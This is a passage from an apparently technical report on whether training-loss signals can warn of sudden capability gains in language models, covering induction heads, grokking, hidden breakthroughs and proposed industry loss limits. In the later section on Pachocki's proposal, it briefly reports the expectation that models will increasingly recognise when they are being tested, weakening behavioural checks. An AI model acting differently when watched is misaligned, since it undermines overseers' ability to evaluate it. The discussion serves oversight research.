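For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. The team did not remove heads from its full-scale models and had only about 15 checkpoints of each, so it could not time the events precisely. It also acknowledges that the model might have learned something more general, such as how to combine layers, that produced both the induction heads and other improvements. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for induction heads robust in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, but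 write that relatively little is known about how they emerge. These doubts concern the mechanism, whereas a monitor would mainly need to know that the bump accompanied a real gain in ability. The in-context learning score supports this for large models too.

### Could an observer have recognised the bump?

Someone with only the average loss would have seen it fall a little faster for a while and could not have known why. An engineer with the log could have ruled out a repair or a change in the learning rate, and also recovery from a spike if the loss had not risen first. An easier stretch of data would still have been a plausible explanation.

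The loss on individual tokens would have been much more informative. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the bump. The model became much better at completing "the Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This pattern is good evidence that the model had begun to rely on repetition. A high loss on a few tokens would not be enough to show this, since outlier tokens also account for much of the height of fast spikes.

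The team also tracked each model's losses on the same 10,000 tokens across checkpoints. They plotted the path of each model's predictions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. The paths turned sharply during the bump. A monitor could look for such turns without knowing which ability to expect, though a change of data or settings might also cause one.

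The bigger problem for a monitor is how early induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues put the window at perhaps 1% to 2% of the way through training for large models, or 2.5 to 5 billion tokens if the runs were about 250 billion tokens long. K2-Horizon's flagship trained on about 15 trillion tokens, at 34 million per step. If its induction heads formed over the same range of tokens, they did so between steps 74 and 147, in the first 0.03% of pre-training.

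At that point, the learning rate is normally still warming up and the loss is falling fast anyway. A detector that compares each value with the previous 1% of the run would not yet have a full window. Larger batches might delay the event, because a model also needs a certain number of updates to learn. Even so, developers worried about hacking need warnings about abilities that probably appear much later.

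### Grammar in BERT

BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained three BERT models from different random starting points. Each model's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The learning-rate warmup had ended at step 10,000, so it could not have caused the drop.

The team looked inside the model for attention heads that specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between "ugly" and "nests" in "ugly nests". It called this specialization syntactic attention structure and measured how often the attention weights correctly identified the word that another word modifies. It also tested the model's grammatical performance with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. The model gets a pair right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a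 higher probability.

The changes came in a consistent order:

1. The attention structure appeared abruptly as the loss began to fall steeply.
2. The attention structure levelled off while the loss kept falling.
3. Accuracy on BLiMP began to rise quickly, during the later part of the drop in loss.

The loss therefore gave some warning, since it began to fall steeply before grammatical ability improved sharply. But both changes happened within the same 10,000 steps, and the loss alone could not have shown that grammar was the ability about to improve.

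To find out whether the structure was necessary, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

L_MLM is BERT's ordinary loss on hidden words, D(xᵢ) is the set of words that depend grammatically on word xᵢ, and γ is the largest attention weight between two linked words. A positive λ penalizes attention to such words, while a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the average results were:

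| Attention structure | Ordinary loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the sudden gain on BLiMP, which is strong evidence that the gain depended on the structure. The suppressed model still scored 67%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have learned some grammar in another way. The last row shows that the loss can be a poor measure of a specific skill, because the model with by far the highest loss did as well on grammar as the untreated one.

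The suppressed models had their own sharp drop in loss at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a different way of predicting words. An alarm based on the loss might have gone off for this drop too. It would have correctly signaled learning, but no comparable jump in grammatical ability followed.

Timing also mattered. Models turned out worse when the team removed the penalty during the early drop than when it did so before or after. Chen and colleagues infer that changing the training setup during a transition can damage a model. They didn't test rollbacks or cuts in the learning rate, but if those have a similar effect, engineers who mistake a transition for an instability could harm the model by trying to fix it.

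### A formula for dating a break

Chen and colleagues locate the start of a sudden change with this formula:

$$\text{break}(f, \Delta) = \arg\max_t \,\bigl[f(t+\Delta) - f(t)\bigr] - \bigl[f(t) - f(t-\Delta)\bigr]$$

Here f is any measurement, t is a training step and Δ is a fixed number of steps. The first bracket is the change over the next Δ steps, and the second is the change over the previous Δ. The formula picks the step where the difference between them is greatest. If accuracy is 50% at step 20,000, 51% at step 25,000 and 60% at step 30,000, then with Δ = 5,000 the value at step 25,000 is 9 − 1 = 8 percentage points. To find the start of a drop in the loss, one has to reverse the sign of the loss first, because otherwise the formula tends to pick the point where a fast decline levels off.

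This is a good way to date a change that is known to have happened, but a poor way to warn of one. The formula has no threshold, so it returns a step even for a curve with no real break. It also requires a measurement from Δ steps later. With a Δ of 5,000, which Chen and colleagues use as an example, half of BERT's drop in loss would be over before anyone could calculate the value for the start of the drop.

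Spikes can also produce large values. Suppose the loss is 0.89, 1.07 and 0.89 at three successive checkpoints because the middle one falls on K2-Horizon's brief spike. With the sign reversed, the formula gives 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, which is twice the height of the spike. For a real drop to produce the same value, the loss would have to fall 0.36 more over the second interval of Δ steps than over the first.

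Chen and colleagues largely avoided this difficulty by analysing only the first 300,000 of their million training steps, because not every copy of the model remained numerically stable after that. A monitor would also have to work during the unstable part of training.

Within the stable part, an observer would have had good reason to suspect learning, because the drop lasted thousands of steps, the loss did not return to its old level, and the same thing happened in every copy. A developer with only one run would not have had the last of this evidence.

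The result comes from a 12-layer model, far smaller than current large ones. Chen and colleagues write that researchers have rarely documented abrupt changes in held-out loss directly. BERT's loss also dropped early by the standards of a modern run, between 2.6 and 3.9 billion tokens into training, at 256 texts of 512 tokens per step. That is within the range where induction heads formed, but this may be a coincidence, since BERT learns a different task.

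An experiment with an artificial language gives some support for the order of events. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues trained transformers on sentences with known grammar rules and known restrictions on which words could go together. Performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve once the models had learned these general structures. Tests of structures that many abilities depend on might therefore give earlier warning than tests of the abilities themselves, but researchers would first have to identify those structures.

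### Grokking and the slingshot effect

The evidence so far supports having monitors ignore loss spikes that recover and investigate lasting drops in loss. Grokking, the late jump in performance on unseen examples, is harder to fit into this approach.

Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied a transformer with about 450,000 parameters that learned division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The model had high accuracy on its training examples by about step 300, but its accuracy on unseen examples did not start to improve until after 100,000 steps. In between, training went through a repeating cycle:

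1. The weights in the last layer grow quickly. The loss stays close to zero, and the features that the earlier layers compute barely change.
2. The model suddenly gets some training examples wrong, and the loss spikes.
3. The last layer's weights stop growing while the features change rapidly. Accuracy on unseen examples often jumps at this point.
4. The loss falls back, and the weights start to grow again.

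Thilak and colleagues call this the slingshot effect. They observed it with Adam and two related optimizers but not with SGD. In models without weight decay or similar controls, grokking happened almost exclusively at the onset of a slingshot. When they raised Adam's constant ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, the spikes disappeared, and the model showed no sign of generalizing even after 500,000 steps.

Ignoring all temporary spikes would have meant missing the most visible sign of grokking in the training loss, but an alarm that went off for every such spike would have been unreliable, because some models had slingshots without grokking. Slingshots also appeared in an image classifier trained on only 1,000 images, too few for the team to expect generalization. Accuracy on unseen examples would have distinguished these cases, but the shape of the spike would not have.

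With well-chosen weight decay, the same arithmetic model generalized about as well, and much sooner, without a clear slingshot, so the spikes were not necessary for generalization either.

### The rounding error behind slingshots

Two studies from 2026 trace the slingshot spikes to the way computers calculate the loss. Suppose the correct answer's logit is ahead of the others by a margin m. (More exactly, m is the correct logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the others.) The gradient on the correct logit can be written in two ways:

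$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1 = -\frac{e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The two forms are mathematically identical, but standard software uses the first. Once m exceeds about 16.6, e⁻ᵐ is so small that adding it to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. The computed gradient on the correct answer then becomes zero while the tiny gradients on the wrong answers remain, so the gradients no longer cancel out as they should.

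*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how the leftover gradients can lead to a spike. These gradients push the average last-layer weights and the average features in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow. Eventually some examples fall back below the threshold, and their missing gradients suddenly return.

Adam has by then adapted to gradients of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. The returning gradient is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 40 times larger. Liu and colleagues calculate that the update to a weight should jump from about 0.00001 to 0.0004, and they observed updates of that size during a spike. The loss rose to about the level of random guessing. Explanations for spikes in large models similarly involve Adam making too large an update when a large gradient follows a long series of small ones. In a slingshot, rounding error produces that sequence.

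The experiments support this explanation well. The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for the loss alone, and also when they forced the gradients to cancel. Raising ε works differently, by limiting how far Adam can enlarge a small gradient.

Liu and colleagues also found that test accuracy rose in steps that coincided with the spikes, and suggest that the disturbance may help by moving the model to a better region. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) find that the effect depends on what else controls the size of the weights. They compared the standard calculation with a corrected one that uses the second form of the gradient.

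| Control on the weights | Effect of slingshot spikes |
|---|---|
| Features rescaled before the output layer, no weight decay | Spikes enlarge the weights, so later updates change them proportionally less |
| Weight decay | Grokking is slower; average test accuracy is 94%, against 100% with the corrected calculation |
| Neither | One spike cuts test accuracy from 61% to 23%; the corrected run continues to 85% |

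The first row may explain why slingshots seemed to help in the earlier experiments. Barron and colleagues describe the effect as an accidental cut in the learning rate. If they are right, the spike changed the training settings in a way no log would have recorded, and this change helped the model.

A slingshot requires conditions very unlike those in a large language-model run. Nearly all the examples in a batch must be past the rounding threshold, where each has a loss of about 0.00000006. K2-Horizon's flagship had an average loss of about 0.9, more than ten million times higher. Barron and colleagues say that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

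Small random batches also make visible spikes unlikely. Liu and colleagues saw no slingshot in one image classifier. About half of its training examples eventually passed the threshold, but the others kept Adam's averages up to date.

They also trained a language model with 110 million parameters and found that only about 3% of tokens in each batch had a loss of exactly zero. Many of these were in predictable phrases such as "example.org". The model's output logits grew abnormally, but higher precision made this worse: after 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss calculation and 498 with a 64-bit one. Liu and colleagues attribute this growth to the uneven frequency of words. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* found that rounding can still ruin a language-model run, but in those cases the loss rose without recovering.

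Grokking may also be a poor guide to large runs because it depends on training repeatedly on the same examples. Lubana and colleagues studied models that rarely saw an example twice, which is closer to how developers usually pre-train language models. They argue that initial memorization of a training set is unlikely to explain sudden gains in that setting.

### Do other spikes help a model learn?

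Some researchers argue that spikes can help training even without a rounding error. In the parabola example from the OPT-175B section, a learning rate that is too high for the curvature makes the weights overshoot the minimum by more at each step. The curvature of a real loss surface varies, so overshooting can carry the weights to a flatter region where the same learning rate is stable and the loss falls again. Researchers call this spike and recovery a catapult.

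*Catapults in SGD* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that spikes in training with SGD are catapults and that catapults promote feature learning. The paper compares the changes in the input that most affect a network's output with those that affect the correct answer. The match improved with catapults. Smaller batches produced more catapults, a better match and better performance on test data. *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which repeated spikes move training towards flatter regions.

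Monitors would be wrong to treat all spikes as noise if spikes in large language models worked this way, but many seem to have a different cause. Large runs use Adam-type optimizers and very large batches. In Wortsman and colleagues' image-text models, which also used an Adam-type optimizer, larger batches made spikes worse, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found with SGD.

The large runs also show little sign that spikes help. BioMatrix's held-out loss was essentially unchanged after its spikes, and Marin 32B's loss was no worse without them. Even if a spike had improved a model's features without noticeably changing the average loss, the model might just have become slightly better at many tasks, with no new ability for an alarm to detect.

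## Learning events that average loss hides

Induction heads and BERT's grasp of grammar were visible in the average loss because they help with so many predictions. An alarm based on average loss would probably miss a skill that helps with far fewer, even if the model learned it abruptly. Researchers have found such hidden events in small models by tracking individual examples, specific tasks or parts of the network. But some loss curves are smooth because the model learned gradually, and some apparent jumps come from the way a test is scored.

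### How abrupt learning can add up to a smooth curve

Average loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, data or training steps. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how this could happen even if a model learned every skill abruptly. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model has either learned a quantum or not. They also assume that a model learns the most useful quanta first, and that the share of predictions using the k-th quantum follows a power law:

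$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here α sets how quickly the shares fall, and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes them add up to 1. Suppose that learning any quantum lowers the loss from b to a on the predictions that use it. After n quanta, the average loss is then approximately

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\, n^{-\alpha}$$

Each quantum, or skill, lowers the loss in one jump, but there are so many jumps, most of them small, that the total follows a smooth curve. Michaud and colleagues also suggest that the number of steps needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to its frequency. If so, a skill that takes ten times as long to learn lowers the average loss only a tenth as much. Learning events would then be harder to see later in a run, when the abilities that worry developers are most likely to appear.

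The theory works on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network has to predict whether three particular bits out of 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. During training, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the overall loss declined smoothly.

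The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens in the Pythia suite, a family of open language models of different sizes. On some tokens, which they call monogenic by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. On most tokens, which they call polygenic, the loss improved at several sizes, suggesting that several quanta contribute to each prediction. In the artificial task, the network had either solved a subtask or not, but the losses on real text did not divide into two such groups. They also compared finished models of different sizes, so the results don't show how abruptly any one model learned during training.

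*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory and concludes that networks learn skills, or quanta, gradually and in parallel rather than one at a time. Even a sharp change in a model's behaviour can have gradual causes. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly became more like induction heads and together produced a sudden transition.

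### Splitting the loss by direction

Following single tokens does not fully separate the skills that a polygenic token depends on. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to do so with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It treats the model's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training as movement through that space:

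1. At regular checkpoints, POLCA finds a direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out the directions it has already chosen. It later discards any direction along which the average loss did not fall over the whole run.
2. For each example and direction, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along that direction.
3. For each direction, it groups the examples whose loss changed in a similar way over time.

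The estimate in the second step is

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \text{a curvature term}$$

where x is an example, b is a direction and θ_t is the set of weights at checkpoint t. The first bracket is the slope of the example's loss along b, and the second is the distance the weights moved along b. For example, a slope of −2 and a movement of 0.01 give a change of −0.02. The curvature term allows for the slope changing along the way.

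Kangaslahti and colleagues use the break formula from the BERT study to find when each curve bends most sharply. A group of examples has a hidden breakthrough if this bend comes, on average, after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

They first tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Its average loss flattened after about 1,000 of 10,000 steps. Grouping output digits by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the hundreds from the tens, for instance, but did not isolate the digits that required carrying a 1. POLCA did:

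| How the digits were grouped | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| By ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| By the effect of individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| By POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| By POLCA with high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

The 51% in the first row is close to what random grouping would give, since two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time.

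The second model had 40 million parameters and trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions left after filtering, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical label. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and its loss along one direction changed suddenly while its ordinary loss stayed smooth. Groups based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

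The Wikipedia model also shows how falling loss on some tokens can cancel out rising loss on others. Along a typical direction, the loss rose for 53% of the tokens. Kangaslahti and colleagues then left these tokens out of the grouping. In one case, the loss on noun phrases that rename the preceding noun moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list.

However, a hidden breakthrough is not necessarily a capability transition. If the total loss on a group of examples falls smoothly, the model is improving on them smoothly, even if one contribution to the improvement arrives suddenly. The experiments do not test whether accuracy on carries jumped at the breakthrough. The 36% also does not measure how abrupt the changes were, because the break formula has no threshold. POLCA is better evidence that average loss hides structure in learning than that it hides sudden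 new abilities.

POLCA would be hard to run on a large model. Finding the high-curvature directions takes a lot of computation, and each direction contains as many numbers as the model has weights, so thirty directions for K2-Horizon's flagship would contain about 11 trillion. The method also needs frequent checkpoints, at most 20 steps apart in the arithmetic experiment and 200 apart in the Wikipedia one. Random directions would need less computation and revealed carries almost as well, but they revealed few late breakthroughs, the kind a monitor would most need to find.

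The published version cannot give a warning during training either, because it chooses directions using checkpoints from the whole run, discards some of them based on how the run ended, and groups examples by their complete curves.

### Ten runs of each Pythia model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) provides more direct evidence of sudden gains. The researchers tested five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each, on short prompts with one correct next token. They counted a capability as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model ranked that token highest, provided it still did so at the end of training.

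The four tasks were copying a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average and in more of their runs. All ten runs at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the main copying prompt, while some runs of the smaller models never did. Runs of the same model size learned the same task at very different training steps. Most runs failed the two-person task even at about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

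The probability of the correct token typically stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens, so an "abrupt" change is one that happened within 0.7% of the run. Checkpoints this far apart can't show whether the change took ten steps or a thousand.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Baherwani and colleagues inserted attention weights from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the weights of up to 16 heads recovered most of the gain. In the copying task, one of these heads had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, much like the two heads behind induction. The team chose the heads that raised the probability most, which favours a positive result, but a recovery this large is still good evidence that learning where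 to attend was holding the model back.

Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. In one task, a model with a single attention layer had to predict 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits in an earlier sequence. The average loss fell in visible jumps, and each jump came when the model learned where to look to predict one of the 16 bits. When the team nudged the model's attention towards the right places, the long flat stretches between jumps disappeared. The jumps were visible in the average because there were only 16 bits to learn, all equally common. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, which had 500 subtasks, some more common than others, similar jumps averaged out to a smooth curve.

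The gains are sudden partly because they were measured on single prompts. Different prompts for the same task crossed the threshold at different steps, so a score averaged over many prompts would rise more gradually. Only seven of the ten runs of the 410-million-parameter model could solve every copying prompt in a larger set. Baherwani and colleagues don't check whether the average loss changed at each jump. They acknowledge that their tasks are simple and that larger models and more complex abilities may behave differently.

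### Do unstable runs learn differently?

The runs appear to be those released with *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much training varies by chance. The study added nine new runs at each of the five sizes, changing only the seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and how the data is shuffled and packed. With the original Pythia runs, the total is 50.

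Training was largely consistent across seeds. Models of every size began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000, about when induction heads normally form, and average test scores followed similar paths. Averages over whole benchmarks can agree while individual answers differ, so these results may not conflict with the varied timing in the newer study. PolyPythias measured the agreement between seeds on individual multiple-choice answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found that it was only about 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end of training.

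Two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had final accuracies more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on at least one task. They were also the only runs with loss spikes. If spikes and accuracy were unrelated, there would be a 1 in 45 chance that the two runs with spikes, out of the ten at that size, were also the two outliers. This suggests that instability can affect a model's final abilities, or that the two have a common cause. But the evidence comes from only two runs, and it does not show that the models gained any abilities when the loss spiked.

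If the two studies number their seeds in the same way, one of the two runs with loss spikes solved every copying prompt, as did six of the eight without, so the results show no simple link between spikes and copying. More importantly for monitoring, the other 48 runs across all sizes had no loss spikes, yet tasks still emerged at widely varying times. An alarm triggered by instability would have missed nearly all of these events.

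### Smooth scores and jumps made by the metric

The best evidence against hidden transitions comes from the OPT models. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* picked six tasks on which performance seemed to jump as models got larger, and tracked performance on them across each model's checkpoints. Accuracy rose steeply but smoothly once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, equivalent to a loss of about 2.1. The paper found no sudden transitions in anything it examined.

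This result supports using the level of the loss as a rough guide to ability, as Pachocki proposes, even when the shape of the curve gives no warning. But it does not rule out hidden transitions. Results for individual tasks fluctuated a lot, and the paper acknowledges that its averages could conceal important patterns. It also found that many tokens became harder to predict while the overall loss was falling, and that larger models later recovered on some of them. It classified tokens by fitting a straight line to each one's perplexity, which could not have distinguished a sudden change from a gradual one.

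A separate dispute concerns jumps between models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that such jumps may come from the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that scores such as exact match jump while the underlying token probabilities and loss improve smoothly.

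For example, suppose that an answer has ten tokens, that a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and that a test gives credit only if all ten are correct:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

The test score rises from near zero to 90% while the model improves steadily on each token. If the same thing happens during training, a monitor that uses only exact match will report a sudden new ability although progress was gradual.

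Later researchers accept part of this criticism. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internals. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and cites results that divide into two groups depending on the random seed.

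*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes many small models that were trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. At many model sizes, models trained from some random seeds did well and others did badly, with few in between. Depending on the seed, the same ability could seem to grow smoothly with model size or to appear suddenly.

A continuous metric can still make steady improvement look sudden, which weakens the reply to Schaeffer that Baherwani and colleagues base on their Pythia results. They argue that the probability of the correct token is continuous and still jumped. But suppose that this probability rises tenfold every 1,000 steps, from one in a million to one in ten. On a graph with a linear scale, it would stay near zero until the last interval and then rise sharply, although the loss on that token fell by the same 2.3 each time.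 Plotting the loss would be a fairer test and might give earlier warning. The attention experiments are harder to explain as an effect of the metric, since they show that a specific change inside the model produced much of the gain.

A jump that comes from the choice of metric can still matter in practice. If hacking into a system takes ten correct steps in a row, the chance of success rises sharply as each step becomes more reliable. The metric dispute affects whether anyone could have predicted the jump, because a smoother measure of the individual steps would have shown progress much earlier.

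### Which measures recover hidden events?

Measures of a known skill are the easiest to use during training. Examples include the in-context learning score and the loss on the correct answers to a set of prompts. These measures need only modest compute, but they can detect only abilities that somebody has thought to test.

Progress measures, which track the growth of a mechanism inside the model, require even more prior knowledge. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers typically analyse the finished mechanism to define a measure, then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This has worked for grokking in modular arithmetic, where the mechanism grew gradually before performance jumped.

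Several other measures do not need a named skill:

| Measure | What it can find | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on many individual tokens | Tokens on which the loss changes suddenly | Someone has to work out what those tokens have in common |
| POLCA | Groups of examples that improve together | Shown only in small models, after training |
| Local learning coefficient | Changes in how freely the weights can move without raising the loss | Versions for single attention heads are expensive and shown only in toy models |
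| Statistical model of several training measurements | Distinct phases of a run | A new phase need not be a new ability |

Individual token losses are probably the most practical measure, because a developer already computes them to get the average and only has to save them. Barez and colleagues describe work by Chang and colleagues (2024) that followed a million held-out tokens through five training runs. For some tokens, the loss rose or fell suddenly at similar points in every run, so these changes were unlikely to be random disturbances. A developer with only one run would need another way to distinguish such changes from the effects of spikes and repairs.

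Statistics on the text a model generates might also reveal changes that average loss hides. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They report a sudden shift towards real words that was not apparent in the loss. But a word counts as correct only if every character is right, so this shift could be partly an effect of the metric, like the jump in the ten-token example.

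A developer could combine the two approaches by using an unaimed measure on a small model to find skills that appear suddenly, then writing tests for those skills and running them on a large model. The OPT study gives some reason to think this could work, since models of different sizes learned the same things in much the same order. This method would not help with abilities that only the large model acquires.

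## Alarms based on held-out loss and on tests of checkpoints

A limit on held-out loss doesn't require a list of abilities to look for, so it could in principle cover abilities that only the largest models acquire. Pachocki proposed such a limit for the whole industry in November 2026. Tests of saved checkpoints require a list, but they can show which ability has changed. Neither alarm depends on the shape of the training curve, so most loss spikes would not trigger either one. However, when a run crosses a loss limit depends heavily on its learning rate, and test scores sometimes collapse and recover for no visible reason.

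### The proposed limits on log-perplexity

In OpenAI's proposal, Pachocki describes pre-training as the source of a model's latent abilities, which prompting and later training then bring out. He expects a measure of pre-training to stay useful after individual benchmarks go out of date. OpenAI measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, as the Hindustan Times reported. Pachocki links these levels to these abilities:

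| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of written step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | An unnamed model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

OpenAI matched abilities to loss levels only after it had seen both, and Pachocki admits that nobody could have known the pairings beforehand. The levels are also approximate. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, so the change could have happened at any loss between the previous model's and 0.76. The table also compares separate models, so it doesn't show whether any of these abilities appeared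 suddenly within a single training run.

Under Pachocki's limit, developers would agree on a first loss level and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would not need to forecast what lies beyond that level. Pachocki expects current methods of checking a model's behaviour to get worse as the loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested. This is a reason for caution even if no new ability appears at the limit. In that case, though, the crossing would still be a false alarm about abilities, and it would halt a developer's largest run.

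### Progress that the loss does not register

Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity, which is a serious weakness in an alarm based on loss. According to thezvi, OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, because nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after pre-training. A loss limit would have given no warning of that progress.

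It is also unclear how much of a model's ability the loss itself explains. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical breakthroughs but points out that almost everything about the models was improving at the same time, so a correlation between loss and ability is unsurprising. The best argument for tracking loss may be that the alternative, a limit on computing power, is worse. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation, and these improvements lower the loss but would not trigger a limit on computing power.

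The lowest possible loss is also unknown. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss can't reach zero. If the minimum on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 halves the loss that a better model could still remove, from 0.16 to 0.08. If the minimum is 0.30, the same fall reduces it by only 17%. Pachocki expects small drops in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so a limit that looks far away could be close.

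### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. If a new tokenizer needs 10% fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information on average, so an equally good model has a loss per token about 11% higher. A loss of 0.91 would become 1.01, a bigger change than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If it did not, some of the flat stretch after GPT-4 could be an artefact that hides real progress.

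Bits per byte avoids this problem by spreading the total loss over the bytes of the text, whose number does not depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N_{\text{tokens}}}{N_{\text{bytes}}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that developers might need this measure to compare their models. Microsoft already uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use OpenAI's evaluation text. It reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies can therefore compare their models, but someone has to share the text without letting it leak into anyone's training data.

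Testing models on a shared text also favours those that trained on similar material. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on. But losses measured on different texts are of little use for comparing models. For example, K2-Horizon's flagship finished mid-training with a loss of 0.41 on its own training data, far below the window where Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities.

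The evaluation text is also small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that a measurement artefact explains the shape of OpenAI's graph, according to thezvi, who doubts it. A small text is a bigger problem for claims about general intelligence than for monitoring one run. If the text contains unusually easy code, the loss is too low at every checkpoint, so much of the error cancels when a developer compares one checkpoint with the next.

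### Noise that a held-out average removes

Measuring every checkpoint on the same text removes the effects of easy batches, duplicate documents and changes in the training mixture on loss. Marin 32B's late jump in training loss did not appear in its held-out loss, and the rise in loss between the two phases of K2-Horizon's flagship would have nearly disappeared if it had been measured on a fixed text.

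A loss spike matters only if the developer saves a checkpoint during it. If the 83 episodes on the accepted trajectory of the flagship's first phase had each lasted four steps, about one checkpoint in 600 would have fallen inside a spike. A few long spikes would raise that figure, but a second measurement a little later would usually show whether a spike had caused the first result.

### Why the learning rate changes the date of a crossing

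Held-out loss still contains the noise that a high learning rate causes, as the repairs to OPT-175B's training run showed. A model in the middle of a run therefore has a higher loss than it would have after the learning rate decayed.

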